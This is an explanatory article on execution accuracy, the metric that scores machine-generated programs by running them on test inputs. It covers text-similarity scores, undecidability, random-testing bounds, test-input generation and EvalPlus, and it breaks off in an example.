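# Execution accuracy: scoring generated programs by running them on test inputs

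## What execution accuracy measures and why programs are run

Execution accuracy is a metric for machine-written programs, which in most current work are generated by a language model from a description in English. Testing software, called a harness, runs each program on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with those of a program known to be correct, or with outputs recorded beforehand. The score is the share of tasks on which every output matches.

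Execution accuracy is a proxy for semantic equivalence, which means that the generated program behaves the same as a correct one on every valid input. No algorithm can decide equivalence for arbitrary programs, which is one reason *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives for checking agreement on a finite sample of inputs instead.

### A pair of leap-year functions

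Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if 400 divides it too. Here are a correct function and one that a model might produce:

```python
def leap_reference(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

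def leap_predicted(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The *predicted program* is the one the system under evaluation produced. The *reference program* is one the evaluators trust, and its outputs serve as the standard. Each year the harness feeds to the functions is a *test input*, and the answer they should return is the *expected output*. The *test suite* for a task is its test inputs together with their expected outputs or checks.

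| Test input | Expected output | Output of the predicted program | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | False | False | yes |
| 2024 | True | True | yes |
| 2000 | True | True | yes |
| 1900 | False | True | no |

A leap-year program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 gives the right answer for 2000. Years divisible by 100 are normally not leap years, but 2000 is one because it is also divisible by 400. The program fails only on century years that are not divisible by 400, such as 1900.

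If the test inputs were 2023, 2024 and 2000, the harness would mark the predicted program correct. This is a *false accept*, a wrong program that the metric marks correct (many papers say "false positive"). A *false reject* is a correct program that the metric marks wrong, for instance because it printed `true` where the stored output has `True`. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains a model to write tests, tracks the share of correct programs that pass and the share of wrong programs that fail.

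Even when tests reject almost all wrong programs, many of the programs that pass can be wrong. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) manually checked programs from one language model, GPT-Neo, that had passed suites of only two tests. Of 12 such programs, 8 were wrong. They report a false positive rate below 1% because they divide the 8 by the 886 wrong programs the model wrote for two-test problems. The model wrote so few correct programs that most of those that passed were wrong.

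### The formula and where the standard comes from

Take $N$ tasks. For task $i$, let $P_i$ be the predicted program, and let its suite have $m_i$ inputs $x_{ij}$ with expected outputs $y_{ij}$. Then

$$\text{execution accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}\mathbf{1}\left[P_i(x_{ij}) = y_{ij}\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the output matches and 0 when it does not. The product over the suite is 1 only if every output matches, and dividing the sum of these products by $N$ gives the mean over tasks. If the suite includes 1900, the leap-year program scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a program that does not compile. Hendrycks and colleagues call the mean over tasks "strict accuracy" and also report the average share of tests passed.

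All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit to the leap-year program, which is right in nearly every year but does not follow the full leap-year rule. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), where the task is to reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, justifies this scoring on the grounds that a partly correct program can fit many examples and still miss the rule behind them.

The expected outputs can come from running a reference program on the same inputs. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, scored machine translations of functions between C++, Java and Python this way, counting a translation as correct if it returned the same output as the reference on every input. Once a reference program exists, getting the expected output for a new test input only requires running the program. The reference may contain a mistake,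 so Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, run several reference programs and keep an input only when they all return the same output.

Evaluators can also work out the expected results in advance, so that they don't need a reference program at evaluation time. APPS, the benchmark of Hendrycks and colleagues, stores pairs of inputs and outputs from programming-contest sites. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to test OpenAI's Codex model. HumanEval attaches unit tests to each task. These are written as assertions, such as `assert leap_predicted(1900) == False`, which halt the run with an error if they are false.

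Execution accuracy depends on comparing outputs because a program can run without error and still compute the wrong thing. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested for this on 44 tutorial tasks in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. For every model compared, fewer than half of the programs that ran produced the expected result.

### Why comparing the text fails

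Scoring generated programs by running them takes work, because somebody has to write tests and the harness has to keep faulty or malicious programs from damaging the machine. Comparing the text of the predicted program with that of the reference is much easier, and was the usual practice for years. The crudest version checks for an exact match. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences the two texts share.

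Here is another leap-year function:

```python
def leap_other(year):
    return year % (4 if year % 100 else 400) == 0
```

The correct function is equivalent to the reference but reads quite differently, while the faulty function repeats the body of the reference word for word up to the point where it stops. Smaller differences can also mislead. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) point out in *SPoC* that `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing when `b` is a true-or-false value, but an exact-match score counts the shorter form as an error.

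Going the other way, one character can reverse a program. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, show a function that checks whether a string reads the same backwards by comparing characters from the two ends and returning False at the first mismatch. Change its `!=` to `==` and it rejects "noon" and accepts "ab". On their scale of surface similarity the two versions score 0.99. (They put the functional similarity at 0.00, which is a little too low, since both versions return False for "abc".)

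Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for every program that their 12-billion-parameter Codex model had produced on HumanEval, then plotted the scores of right and wrong programs separately for each task. The two distributions overlapped heavily, even though a wrong program is certain to behave differently from the reference. A BLEU score is therefore weak evidence of correctness, and they concluded that a higher score may not mean more working programs.

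Hendrycks and colleagues found that as problems went from introductory to interview to competition level, GPT-Neo's strict accuracy fell from 3.9% to 0.57% to zero, but its BLEU score rose from 27.1 to 29.1 to 29.3.

The translation results of Lachaux and colleagues are the starkest evidence against exact match. Only 3.1% of their C++ to Java translations were identical to the reference, but 60.9% returned the expected outputs. Their case against BLEU seems weaker than they suggest. They write that BLEU does not correlate well with correct behaviour, yet their six translation directions rank in the same order on BLEU and execution accuracy, from Java to C++ (BLEU 97.0, 80.9% correct) down to Python to Java (BLEU 64.6, 24.7% correct). BLEU does hide the size of the gap, since the Python to Java score is still fairly high when about three in four translations fail.

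Later scores are meant to capture more than wording. CodeBLEU adds comparisons of the programs' syntax trees and of how data flows through them. CodeBERTScore compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of code so that related pieces get similar numbers. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) tested CodeBERTScore on the output of ten models over two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Its correlation with passing the tests was 0.16, slightly lower than the 0.19 for a scaled count of the character edits between program and reference. CodeBERTScore tracked that edit count closely, with a correlation of 0.72 (a different coefficient, so only roughly comparable), and Naik suggests using it to estimate how much editing a program would need.

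These scores do better in *MATCH* (2025), which reports correlations with functional correctness between 0.33 and 0.55 for CodeBERTScore, and between 0.13 and 0.46 for BLEU, on HumanEval tasks in several programming languages.

An experiment by Dristi and Dwyer suggests why the figures vary so much. They used four metrics, including CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore, to score the similarity of pairs of programs. Some pairs behaved identically. The others behaved differently, and were either solutions to unrelated problems or a program and its mutant, a copy with one small fault. The average CodeBERTScore was 0.89 for the equivalent pairs, 0.71 for the unrelated programs and 0.99 for the mutants. All four metrics scored the mutants above the equivalent programs. A text-based score can therefore appear to work well on a collection where the wrong programs are badly wrong, and fail where they are nearly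 correct, like the leap-year function. As models improve, more of their errors will probably be of the second kind.

Researchers still use text scores. Dristi and Dwyer counted 93 papers between 2021 and 2025 that used CodeBLEU for evaluation. Some recent papers, such as *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026), use CodeBLEU as a secondary measure and test results as the primary one.

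### How the metric came into use

Researchers working on database queries were using the term "execution accuracy" by 2017. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) released WikiSQL in *Seq2SQL*. It is a collection of 80,654 questions about Wikipedia tables, each with a query in the database language SQL that answers it. They ran each predicted query and divided the number that returned the correct result by the number of questions. Since each query runs on one table, the product in the formula above has a single factor.

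They also reported exact text match, because the two scores make different errors. Text match rejects a correct query if two conditions joined by AND are in a different order, while execution accuracy can accept a wrong query that happens to return the right answer on the test data. Their system scored 59.4% on execution accuracy and 48.3% on exact text match.

Zhong and colleagues also trained on execution results, with a reward of +1 for a query that returned the correct result, −1 for one that ran but returned a different result, and −2 for one that was not valid SQL. A year later, *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) used a similar approach for Karel, a small teaching language that moves a robot around a grid. Training on behaviour raised the share of programs that generalised correctly but lowered the share that reproduced the reference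 text, so scoring by text would have shown a decline.

Execution accuracy was later applied to general-purpose languages. Kulal and colleagues collected 18,356 C++ programs from a contest site and had people describe them line by line in pseudocode. They accepted a program generated from the pseudocode only if it compiled and printed the expected output on both public and hidden tests. In 2020, Lachaux and colleagues called their version for translated functions "computational accuracy".

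In 2021, Chen and colleagues cited both as precedents for judging functions written from English descriptions the same way. Their main argument was that human programmers already judge code by whether it passes tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. APPS, a larger benchmark from the same year, has 10,000 problems and 131,777 tests.

Evaluators now use execution accuracy to compare models, usually as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard. Researchers also use test results to choose among sampled programs, as in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), and to reward models in training, as in *CodeMidas* (2026).

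### The procedure

*Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) follows the basic form closely. The model writes one program for each of 1,007 tasks, and the harness abandons a task at the first failed test, since no later success could change a product that already contains a zero. In general, the evaluator's steps are these:

1. Choose the test inputs for each task.
2. Obtain the expected output for each input, by running a reference program or from storage.
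3. Run the predicted program on each input, under a time limit.
4. Compare each output with the expected one.
5. Count the task as solved only if every output matches.
6. Divide the number of solved tasks by the number of tasks.

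## What agreement on sampled inputs shows

A predicted program can match the reference on every test input and still differ from it on an untested one. No method can rule this out for all programs. If evaluators know how they drew the inputs, they can calculate how likely the tests were to miss a difference of a given size. For some kinds of program, they can prove that the two are equivalent.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

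The obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes running on a given input. Some cases are easy. For example, `while True: pass` runs forever. But no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input, a result that dates back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

Suppose somebody did write such an algorithm, as a function `halts(program, data)` that reads the text of a program and returns True if the program would finish on that data. Then anyone could use it to write this:

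```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it enters the endless loop if `halts` returns True and returns 0 if `halts` returns False. `halts` is wrong either way, so no such function can exist.

Equivalence is undecidable for the same reason. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and put them inside a new leap-year function (assuming, for simplicity, that `a` never crashes):

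```python
def wrapped(year):
    a(i)                          # ignore the result
    return leap_reference(year)
```

If `a` finishes on `i`, then `wrapped` returns the right answer for every year, so it is equivalent to `leap_reference`. If `a` runs forever, `wrapped` never returns anything. A procedure that could decide whether `wrapped` and `leap_reference` are equivalent would therefore also decide whether `a` halts on `i`, and no procedure can do that for every `a` and `i`. Using a simple reference doesn't avoid this problem, since `leap_reference` is a one-line function.

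Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much more general result. In modern terms, it covers any property of what a program computes, rather than of its text, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it identifies leap years correctly, though it is easy to check whether a program contains a `while` loop. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions.

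Real computers have finite memory, so a program that receives no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. In principle, a harness could run the program until one of these happens. But a machine with only a million bits of memory has 2 to the power 1,000,000 possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so this could take too long, and in practice harnesses impose a time limit.

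Running a program on every valid input shows whether it always gives the expected output, if there are few inputs and every run finishes. A leap-year function restricted to the years 1 to 9999 needs 9,999 runs. Most tasks take strings or lists and have far too many inputs for this.

### Test sets that would settle the question

In 1972 Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, which seems to contradict Dijkstra.

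The theorem is about test criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a test set is good enough, such as "run every statement at least once". *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) gives the two conditions a criterion has to meet. It is *reliable* if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on a program. It is *valid* if, for every error in a program, at least one of those test sets reveals the error. If a criterion is valid, a faulty program fails at least one of the test sets that satisfy it. If the criterion is also reliable, the program fails all of them. So a program that passes any one of these test sets has no errors.

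For the faulty leap-year function, the criterion "include one year divisible by 4 and one that is not" is valid because the set {1900, 2023} meets it and exposes the fault. It is not reliable because {2024, 2023} also meets it but does not expose the fault. The criterion "use only years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable because the function passes on every such set, so no such set exposes the fault and the criterion is not valid.

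Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example that running every statement in a program, or even every path, is not usually enough. The faulty function has a single statement, so one test with 2024 runs all of it.

The theorem is useful only if testers can tell that a criterion has both properties. According to Zhu and colleagues, William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion has both, and researchers turned to practical approximations.

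Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin (1982) proposed two notions of a good test set, which Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) state in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. Under the first, a test set is good for a program if agreement with the correct program on that set implies that the two are equivalent. Small sets of this kind always exist. If the program is wrong, one input that exposes the error is enough (1900, for the leap-year function), and if the program is right, any set will do. But when a program has passed, confirming that the test set was good means confirming that the program is equivalent to the correct one, which is the original question.

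The second notion starts from a list of alternative programs. A test set is *adequate* if every alternative that behaves differently from the program gives a different output on at least one test input. Suppose the alternatives to the correct leap-year function are one that checks only for divisibility by 4 and one that also excludes centuries but omits the exception for multiples of 400. The inputs 1900 and 2000 are adequate, because the first alternative is wrong for 1900 and the second for 2000. An adequate test set can still miss a fault that isn't on the list. The function `year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0`, which omits the check for divisibility by 4, is right for both 1900 and 2000 but wrongly classifies 2023 as a leap year.

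Bergadano and Gunetti built such test sets automatically. Their system finds an alternative program that fits the tests so far, searches for an input on which it differs from the original, and adds that input to the set. If the search finds no such input, the system treats the alternative as equivalent and drops it. This step also requires deciding equivalence, which they had to approximate by stopping the search after a set time.

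### How many random tests are enough

Random testing cannot give certainty, but it lets evaluators put a number on the risk. Let $D$ be the probability distribution from which they draw the test inputs, and let $e$ be the share of inputs, weighted by $D$, on which the two programs differ. One random test misses the difference with probability $1-e$. If the draws are independent, $n$ tests all miss it with probability

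$$(1-e)^n$$

To keep this at or below some small probability $d$, evaluators need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/d)}{-\ln(1-e)}, \qquad\text{for which}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/d)}{e}\ \text{is always enough.}$$

The simpler formula works because $-\ln(1-e)$ is never smaller than $e$, and for small $e$ the two are nearly equal.

The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, and in each cycle the faulty leap-year function is wrong for the three century years that are not divisible by 400. If the harness draws years uniformly from a full cycle, $e$ is 3/400, or 0.75%.

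| Random years tested | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 398 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |

A 95% chance of detection therefore takes 398 tests (the simpler formula gives 400). A tester who knows the leap-year rule needs only one test, using the year 1900.

Rarer faults quickly become impractical to find by random testing. If a function is wrong for one of the $2^{64}$ values of a 64-bit integer, detecting the fault with 95% probability takes about $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ uniform random tests. At a million tests a second, that would take about 1.75 million years.

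By the same formula, a program that differs from the reference on at least 1% of inputs has at most a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports a much larger check. The system translated Zopfli, a 3,000-line Google compression library, from C into Rust, and Jain validated the translation against the original on 1,000,000 inputs. If those inputs were independent draws from one distribution, a translation that was wrong on more than three inputs in a million would have had less than a 5% chance of matching on all of them.

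That 5% is the chance that a program this faulty would pass. If the model writes few correct programs, the chance that a passing program is this faulty can be much higher.

### The guarantee covers the distribution

Suppose the harness draws years only from 1901 to 2099. The only century year in that range is 2000, which the faulty function gets right, so $e$ is zero and the function will pass any number of tests. The formula still holds, but it bounds only the share of disagreements under $D$, and 1900 has zero probability under $D$.

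Whether this matters depends on what the program is for. Zhu and colleagues call random testing *representative* when the test distribution matches the way people will use the software. Years from 1901 to 2099 might represent the use of an appointment calendar quite well, and the faulty function is correct for all of them. They would be a bad choice for testing a program that dates old documents.

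*Correctness evaluation of LLM-generated code* (Avagian, 2026) defines correctness in terms of the input distribution. A program's degree of reliability is the probability that it returns a right answer on a random input, which is $1-e$ when the reference is correct. A program is absolutely correct if that probability is 1. Avagian also divides the inputs into groups that correspond to different requirements of the task, and asks for at least one test from each. The leap-year rule has four such groups. In a 400-year cycle, 300 years are not divisible by 4, 96 are divisible by 4 but not by 100, three are divisible by 100 but not by 400, and one is divisible by 400. Since the faulty function is wrong about every year in the third group, one test from each group is certain to catch the fault. This method depends on finding the right groups, and it can still miss a fault that affects only part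 of a group.

The random-sampling formula doesn't apply to most test suites, because people chose the inputs by hand. Well-chosen inputs can be far better than random ones at exposing errors, as 1900 is here, but passing them gives no figure for $e$. Programs that generate random test inputs define a distribution, even if nobody has written it down.

### Choosing among many candidates

The bound so far applies to one program, fixed before anyone draws the tests. Evaluators and developers often have many candidates and keep whichever passes, which gives a wrong program more chances to get through. If there are $M$ wrong candidates, each differing from the reference on at least a share $e$ of inputs, the probability that at least one passes all $n$ tests is at most

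$$M(1-e)^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(M/d)}{e}\ \text{is enough.}$$

If a wrong program fails on at least 1% of inputs, about 300 tests reduce the risk of accepting it to 5%. But if 1,000 programs each fail on exactly 1% of inputs, about 49 of them would be expected to pass 300 tests. It takes about 990 tests to reduce the risk of even one passing to 5%. A thousand times as many candidates therefore requires only about 3.3 times as many tests, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This calculation assumes that whoever wrote the candidates had not seen the tests.

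Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, used agreement on sampled inputs to choose among candidates with no expected outputs at all. Their method, MBR-Exec, samples a set $\mathcal{P}$ of programs for the same task from OpenAI's Codex, runs them all on a small set $T$ of test inputs, and picks the program that disagrees with the fewest others:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[p(t) \neq p'(t)\right]$$

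Two programs count as equivalent only if their outputs match on every input in $T$, and a program that crashes or exceeds the limits on time and memory matches nothing. This sorts the working candidates into groups with identical outputs, and the formula selects from the largest group. Ties go to the program to which the model gave the highest probability. (MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a method borrowed from machine translation.)

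MBR-Exec is based on the idea that a model can write a correct program in many ways that all behave alike. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, MBR-Exec with 25 samples and one test input reached 63.6% execution accuracy, compared with an average of 48.5% for a single sample. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, two or three test inputs worked clearly better than one, but two and three did not differ significantly.

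Some of the gain comes from discarding programs that don't run. On Spider, discarding those and taking the most probable of the rest did better than MBR-Exec. Agreement among candidates is also weaker evidence than agreement with a trusted reference. Suppose 15 of 25 leap-year candidates check only for divisibility by 4 and the other 10 are correct. On the input 2024, all 25 agree, so the vote cannot separate them. On 1900, they split 15 to 10, and MBR-Exec picks a faulty one.

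### Getting more than a sample

For programs that only add, subtract and multiply their inputs, a few random tests come close to a proof. Each such program computes a polynomial, and so does the difference between two of them. If that difference is not zero everywhere, it can be zero at only a limited share of points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the limit. Suppose the difference has total degree at most $q$, and each input is an independent uniform draw from a finite set $S$ of numbers. Then two programs $P$ and $R$ that compute different polynomials agree on a random test with probability

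$$\Pr[P(x) = R(x)] \le \frac{q}{|S|}$$

For example, suppose one program computes $(x+y)^2$ and the other computes $x^2+y^2$. Their outputs differ by $2xy$, which has degree 2. Polynomial identity testing compares the outputs on random inputs. If the harness draws $x$ and $y$ from a million different integers, one test misses the difference with probability at most two in a million, and two tests both miss it with probability at most four in a trillion.

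Evaluators don't know $e$ in the general bound, but the lemma guarantees that it is at least $1 - q/|S|$. This guarantee requires a known limit on the degree and exact arithmetic, with no rounding or overflow. A branch such as `if x == 7: return 0` breaks the guarantee, and the lemma doesn't cover the leap-year functions either, because taking a remainder is not a polynomial operation.

Bounded equivalence checking can handle branches and remainders. A tool translates both programs into a logical formula that is true only for an input on which they differ, and a solver searches for such an input up to a fixed size. With years up to 9999, the solver would find a year such as 100 or 1900 on which the faulty leap-year function and the reference differ. For `leap_other`, the correct function that is written differently, it would show that no year in that range gives a different result from the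 reference.

If the solver finds no difference between two programs, this proves that they agree, but only up to the bound. The tool usually limits how many times each loop may repeat, so it can miss a difference that appears only on longer inputs. The tool's translation of the programs must also match how the language behaves, and the solver has to finish. The SpotIt study applies this kind of search to database queries.

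A proof that a program meets its specification can cover every valid input of any size. The specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. Whoever writes the program also writes the proof, and software called a verifier checks it. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the verifier does not have to decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. It rejects any program whose proof it cannot confirm, even if the program is correct.

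*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind built from 1,006 programming-contest problems, using Rust and the Verus verifier. It leaves out problems that need features Verus does not support, such as floating-point arithmetic. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested, wrote code that passed the tests on 97.51% of the problems. When given the benchmark's own code and specification and asked only for the proof, it succeeded on 13.82%. When it had to write the specification, code and proof together, it succeeded on 6.76%.

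The benchmark's code was already correct, so every failure on the proof task was a correct program without an acceptable proof. An evaluation that required proofs would have rejected many correct programs. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 found proofs for 48.5% after up to ten rounds of repair using the verifier's error messages, compared with 20.5% in ten independent attempts. Newer models may well do better.

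Proofs also depend on the specification being right. Xie and colleagues ask that a specification be *sound*, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, and *complete*, meaning that every program that satisfies it is correct. For example, a leap-year specification might require False for years not divisible by 4 and True for years divisible by 4 but not by 100. This specification is sound, but it is incomplete because it omits years divisible by 100, so someone could prove that the faulty function satisfies it.

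The benchmark's human reviewers missed mistakes like this. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. To find such mistakes, Xie and colleagues turned 85% of the postconditions into runnable programs and checked whether these accepted wrong outputs for valid inputs. They reviewed the remaining postconditions by hand. They found 60 incomplete postconditions, about 6% of the benchmark, and had them corrected.

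Testing on sampled inputs can miss an incomplete postcondition for the same reason it can miss a faulty program. Xie and colleagues again used it to score model-written postconditions, running them on stored correct and incorrect outputs, because they judged that current models could not reliably prove two postconditions equivalent.

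## Producing the test inputs

A well-chosen input, such as the year 1900 for a leap-year program, can expose a fault that random inputs often miss, and much of the work of building a test suite is finding such inputs. Evaluators must also check that each input is valid for the task, because correct programs can fail on invalid inputs.

### Where inputs come from

The simplest way to get test inputs is to have someone who understands the task write them. This takes time, so people write few tests, and half of the tasks in HumanEval have seven or fewer. Contest organisers write much larger suites, with inputs designed to catch particular mistakes, but they rarely publish them. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason that people who build datasets from contest problems have to make their own tests. Experts also sometimes write incorrect tests, and the paper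 mentions one from the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest.

Random values are easy to generate, since a program can draw years between 1 and 9999 without any knowledge of calendars, but they mostly produce typical cases. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks for the total length of the paths from every node of a tree to the root. A naive program walks each path separately, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the naive program needs about a million steps and finishes quickly. If the same nodes form a single chain, it needs about five billion. A random generator will practically never produce a chain, so the slow program passes.

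Random inputs can also produce the same answer nearly every time. Few random strings are palindromes, so a palindrome checker that always returns False would pass almost every random test. To avoid this, He and colleagues have a language model list the possible kinds of answer and write a separate input generator for each.

Another approach is to change existing inputs slightly, which testers call mutation. (Mutants, by contrast, are faulty copies of a program made by slightly changing its code.) DeepMind used input mutation to build CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems introduced in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). It flipped bits, raised or lowered integers and swapped characters in strings. It then ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. The new inputs, together with some filtering of the problems,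 cut the estimated share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%.

Those figures are from 2022 and do not count programs that are correct but too slow. According to He and colleagues, 46% of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests would have failed the contests' own tests because they were too slow. Small changes to small inputs do not produce the large inputs that slow programs fail on.

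A language model can read the task description and suggest inputs much as a person would. It can also meet conditions that random changes usually break, such as a rule that the input must be a palindrome. But it cannot write out a graph with a million nodes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, found models putting a snippet of code inside the test data in place of a long list. When they asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, directly for tests, 74% of its responses were instead programs that solved the problem.

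Models may also favour inputs whose outputs they can easily predict. Liang and colleagues trained a small model to write inputs together with their expected outputs. In one version of the training, they rewarded valid and correct tests but gave no reward for exposing wrong programs. The share of correct tests rose from 28.59% to 47.04%, but the share of known wrong programs that the inputs exposed fell from 24.06% to 21.60%. The model seems to have drifted towards inputs that were easy to predict.

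Many recent systems ask the model to write a program that generates inputs. A few lines of code can print a chain of a million nodes, and a new random seed gives a new input. In Wang and colleagues' system, the model first lists the problem's constraints and the mistakes contestants are likely to make. It then writes a generator with settings for the input's size and shape, and about 20 commands that run it with different settings. The random seed depends on the text of the command, so the same command produces the same input on any machine, and adding a meaningless label to the command produces a new input. Running each command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each five times gives 98.

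The most targeted inputs are designed to break a particular wrong program. He et al. ask a model to describe several flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search, and to work out when each would fail or run too slowly. The model then writes an input generator for each situation. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) instead gives the model an actual faulty program and a correct one, and asks for tests that only the correct program passes. A harness can confirm this by running both. *CodeHacker* (2026) applies the same method to checkers, the programs that judge outputs when a problem has several right answers.

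These sources complement each other because each tends to expose different mistakes. For every problem, He and colleagues collect 10 inputs that the model writes directly, 20 random inputs (or 10 for each kind of answer), and 10 inputs from each generator aimed at a flawed solution.

### Input contracts

Task descriptions often leave out some limits on their inputs. The leap-year task asks for a year, and the traditional calendar has no year 0, because 1 BC is followed by AD 1. The reference function returns True for 0, but another correct program might just as reasonably stop with an error message. If the harness tests 0, it will mark that program wrong.

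Execution accuracy requires every output to match, so one invalid input can make a correct program fail even if it passes all the valid tests. To prevent this, the harness discards any input that breaks the *input contract*, a machine-checkable statement of which inputs are valid, such as `assert year >= 1`.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem of invalid inputs with topological sorting, the task of ordering items so that each comes after the items it depends on. In a valid input, no item depends on itself, directly or through others. If a generator produces an input with such a cycle, no correct order exists, and correct programs may print different things, crash or run forever. Wang and colleagues say that invalid inputs cause false accepts as well as false rejects. An extra test can never turn a failure into a pass, so the false accepts presumably occur when invalid inputs replace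 valid ones that would have exposed a fault.

Agreement among correct programs is a poor substitute for a contract. In CodeContests, 30 correct programs had agreed on every mutated input, but Wang and colleagues found that only 67.1% of the dataset's tests were valid. Correct programs can agree on an invalid input by accident, for instance because they all use the same formula. A correct program that works differently may then fail the test.

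*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the Python programs that CodeContests lists as correct on the dataset's own tests. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these programs failed. In some cases the cause was an invalid input, such as a zero where the problem description specified a positive number. In others the problem had several right answers and the tests accepted only one.

Wang and colleagues avoid invalid inputs by having a second model write a *validator*, a program that reads an input and lists the constraints it breaks. The first model uses this feedback to correct its generator until every input passes. Wang and colleagues test the validator on the example inputs from the problem statement, which should all be valid. This catches a validator that is too strict but not one that fails to check a constraint. They report that 100% of the tests in their new dataset are valid, but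 this means only that the tests pass the validators. They acknowledge that a few invalid inputs remain.

Xie and colleagues used a stricter form of contract for VeriContest. Human experts reviewed each problem's precondition, and a generator was accepted only if the Verus verifier could prove that all its outputs met that precondition. This gave an average of 246.4 tests per problem. The proof guarantees that the inputs are valid if the precondition is right, but valid inputs can still be poor at exposing faults.

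### EvalPlus

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), the authors combined several of these methods in a system called EvalPlus and used it to extend HumanEval. For each of the 164 tasks, they did the following:

1. They showed ChatGPT the reference program and some existing test inputs, and asked for new inputs that would exercise difficult cases. Three different prompts produced about 30 of these *seeds* per task.
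2. They put the seeds in a pool. The system repeatedly picked an input from the pool at random and changed it according to its type. For example, it added 1 to a number or subtracted 1 from it, removed or repeated part of a string, and removed, repeated or changed an item in a list.
3. If the new input satisfied the task's contract, it went into the pool and could change again later. The process aimed for 1,000 additional inputs, with a limit of one hour. Liu and colleagues had written contracts by hand for 83 of the tasks.
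4. They ran each predicted program and the reference program on all the inputs and compared the outputs. Before doing this they rewrote the reference programs, because some of the originals were wrong.

The changes depend on type, so a list of numbers stays a list of numbers. The system might change [5, 3, 2, 8] to [5, 3, 2, 9] or [5, 3, 8], and then change those again. It also stores and reuses values from earlier inputs, which makes the new inputs more likely to meet unstated conditions.

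The mean number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The 9.6 is higher than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues reported, mainly because it includes more than 100 random comparisons on each of four tasks. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed were wrong. Nearly all of the 26 models that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower on the new tests.

One of the wrong programs came from ChatGPT. The task was to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. In outline, the program did this:

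```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

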